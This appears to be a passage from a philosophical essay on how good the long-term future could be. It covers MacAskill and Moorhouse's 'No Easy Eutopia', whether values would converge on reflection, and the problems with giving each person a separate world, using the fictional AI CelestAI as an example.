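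Some participants are much more pessimistic about other people. One says that giving part of the future to an average person's extrapolated values would be worth about as much as giving it to a paperclip maximizer, and cites a tabloid story about a nineteen-year-old British lottery winner who spent £9.7 million on parties, cocaine and other pleasures, rather like Hoppy Times. Others reply that a newspaper story about one unusual man is no guide to most of humanity. Somebody also points out that he gave his mother, aunt and sister a million pounds each. In any case, what a teenager does with sudden wealth is poor evidence of what he would want after centuries of thought.

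Carlsmith doesn't accept the bleakest version of his own argument, which would have people distrust even their future selves, whose values might shift slightly after something as minor as a documentary or indigestion. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He blames much of the problem on imagining one person with unlimited power. We already live among people whose values differ from ours, and we manage partly because none of them has that power. But dividing power isn't enough by itself, because a peaceful world shared by machines that want staples and machines that want drawing pins would be no use to us.

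### How good a future has to be

Whether small differences are disastrous depends partly on how narrow the range of very good futures is. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill in *Better Futures*, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free. It has no war, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Most of us would surely prefer a guarantee of this future to a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this intuition is probably wrong, because such a world could still miss most of what is valuable.

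A future that grants people's wishes might still have far too few people, treat its digital beings as property, or give people the wrong kind of well-being. A future full of blissful minds with no friendships or knowledge would be extremely good if hedonism is true, but terrible according to most objective-list theories of well-being. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a future's value may be the product of several such factors, so a very low score on one makes the total very low. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future scores only about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 99.9% scores about 0.48.

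These results depend heavily on multiplying the factors. If we averaged them instead, the average future would score 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse support multiplication with the example of someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression, which might reduce their well-being to near an ordinary level. That is plausible, but an ordinary life is far from worthless. The factors may also rise and fall together, since a society wise enough to get one thing right might get the others right too. If all five factors always had the same score, multiplying them would give the average future a score of about 0.17, more than five times what it would be if the factors were independent.

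The researcher Carl Shulman raises a different problem in a discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay. If a good future depends on getting a huge number of things right, we will still fail after fixing one of them. Shulman therefore thinks the most important cases are those where people tend to get things right unless some catastrophe stops them. MacAskill answers that Shulman is right if there are a hundred factors, but that with five it may be worth fixing one.

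A low score on this scale also doesn't mean life is bad. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse warns against thinking of a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value as barren or hollow. Its people could be far better off than anyone alive today, and all their joy would be real. So accepting everything in *No Easy Eutopia* doesn't justify calling the shards hell, since Light Sparks enjoys learning magic just as much even if a better universe was possible.

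### Whether reflection would help

In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would find the target by thinking carefully about what is good. People with very different outlooks now agree that health and money are valuable, but largely because both are useful whatever else you want. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for.

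Social pressure also makes people look more alike than they are. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. In a shard, with no outside pressure, views like these might diverge again.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking away from a shared starting point. After ten metres, people must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. A commenter on Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) calculates that if people wander at random, the average distance between them grows with the square root of time, so reflecting a hundred times as long would leave them ten times as far apart.

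But reflection may still lead people to agree if good arguments move them in the same direction. Mathematicians may begin with different hunches and still accept the same proof. *Moral realists* think there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and if they are right, ethics might work in a similar way. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this would make shared beliefs more likely, but add that the moral truth could be so strange that people wouldn't want to act on it. If there are no such facts, they see little reason why different people would arrive at exactly the same values, since reflection involves so many choices. People would have to decide, for example, how much weight to give their intuitions and how far to let an argument move them from their present views.

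They are therefore more doubtful than many people that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. If something about value itself makes human minds converge, it might do the same for aliens and AIs. If nothing does, being human probably isn't enough to make people agree exactly. This reasoning is strong if a good future requires exact agreement, but much weaker if the ruler who weights happiness and discovery differently from you can still give you 92% of what you want.

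People might also refuse to act on the values they would reach after reflection. Suppose you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after a thousand years of thought you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger. Most people would still buy the present, and it isn't obvious that this would be a mistake. So what someone would value on reflection may not be a better guide to their good than what they value now.

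In the 2026 discussion, Moorhouse describes a split between people who think a great future must be recognizably human, even if its AI rulers have reflected deeply and do nothing we would find offensive, and people who hope for successors with values very different from ours. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger, is closer to the second group. He argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that we should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they think about moral arguments. He thinks locking in today's values would be much worse. People who have thought about the future for years still disagree about it, although Yudkowsky has in mind a far longer period of reflection.

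Thinking about extreme cases can also bring someone closer to ordinary opinion. MacAskill, who is one example, used to be known for comparing outcomes by their total well-being. According to Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, he has become troubled that this approach favours trillions of copies of whichever digital life scores best. He now defends *saturationism*, the view that well-being stops adding value once there are enough similar lives. Many people who are horrified by a universe of identical bliss would welcome the change.

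### Separate worlds for separate people

If people won't agree about the best way to live, an AI could give each group its own world. CelestAI does something like this. Omar could have bliss and Nadia discovery, without either having to persuade the other.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that bargains between people with different values are the most likely route to a very good future. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority everything else, and both would get nearly all they wanted. Sometimes people wouldn't need to separate, because those who value only bliss and those who value mainly wisdom might agree to create people who have both. Such bargains are a large part of why MacAskill now thinks that the future, if we survive, will on average be worth 5–10% of the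 best possible one, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%.

Separate worlds work less well when people care about how others live. Nadia may want a life of discovery for her daughter as well as for herself, while her daughter may choose to become a wirehead. Putting them in separate worlds won't give both women what they want. A liberal might reply that Nadia's wish shouldn't count, because it concerns somebody else's life. That seems right as a rule about who gets to decide, but Nadia still loses something she cares about. Religious people who want everyone to worship their god will lose even more. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that two groups devoted to different gods may find it harder to bargain with each other than with an environmentalist, since nobody can worship both gods.

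Separation may also make these disagreements harder to resolve. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013) suggests bringing people with different moral views together so that they sympathize with one another and perhaps adopt some of each other's values. Residents who only meet ponies made to suit them would have few chances to do this.

Cruelty to created minds is a more serious failure. If every resident rules their own world, so does the serial killer, and his victims can't leave. We could forbid anyone to create minds that suffer, but then people would have to agree on a shared rule after all. They would also have to decide whether it forbids creating a mind like Butterscotch, who is happy but had no choice about whom to love. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the same question about digital servants designed to enjoy serving. A majority strong enough to ban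 cruel worlds could also ban harmless ones, including the blissful world Omar wants.

The stakes are high even if very few worlds are cruel. On some views, good things can add only so much value to a future, and terrible things count separately, so the good doesn't cancel them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if one solar system's worth of common-sense utopia gets us halfway to that limit, using even one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things could stop a future from being mostly great. That is about one star's worth of the resources in the part of the universe we could ever affect. Someone who holds such a view has good reason to insist on inspecting everybody's shard.

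People who object to cruelty could offer to pay the killer to stop, and he might accept. But paying people not to be cruel gives others a reason to threaten cruelty. Someone who doesn't care about created minds could threaten to torture a billion of them unless Nadia handed over her galaxy. Whether or not she paid, she would be worse off than if they could not bargain.

Resources are limited too, although most people would hardly notice. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, or roughly two and a half for everyone alive today. That is plenty for someone who wants a garden and a piano, but less than a billionth of what someone would want if they thought that twice as many happy people is always twice as good. If only one person held this view, the others might sell them their unused galaxies cheaply. But if one person in a thousand held it, those eight million or so people would have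 only 2,500 galaxies each, even if they bought every galaxy and shared them equally.

An equal division would also be hard to maintain. Residents can create new minds, and if each new mind is entitled to a share, whoever creates the most minds will soon control the largest share. If new minds get nothing, they depend entirely on the people who made them. Either way, enforcing the rule in every world at once would require someone about as powerful as CelestAI.
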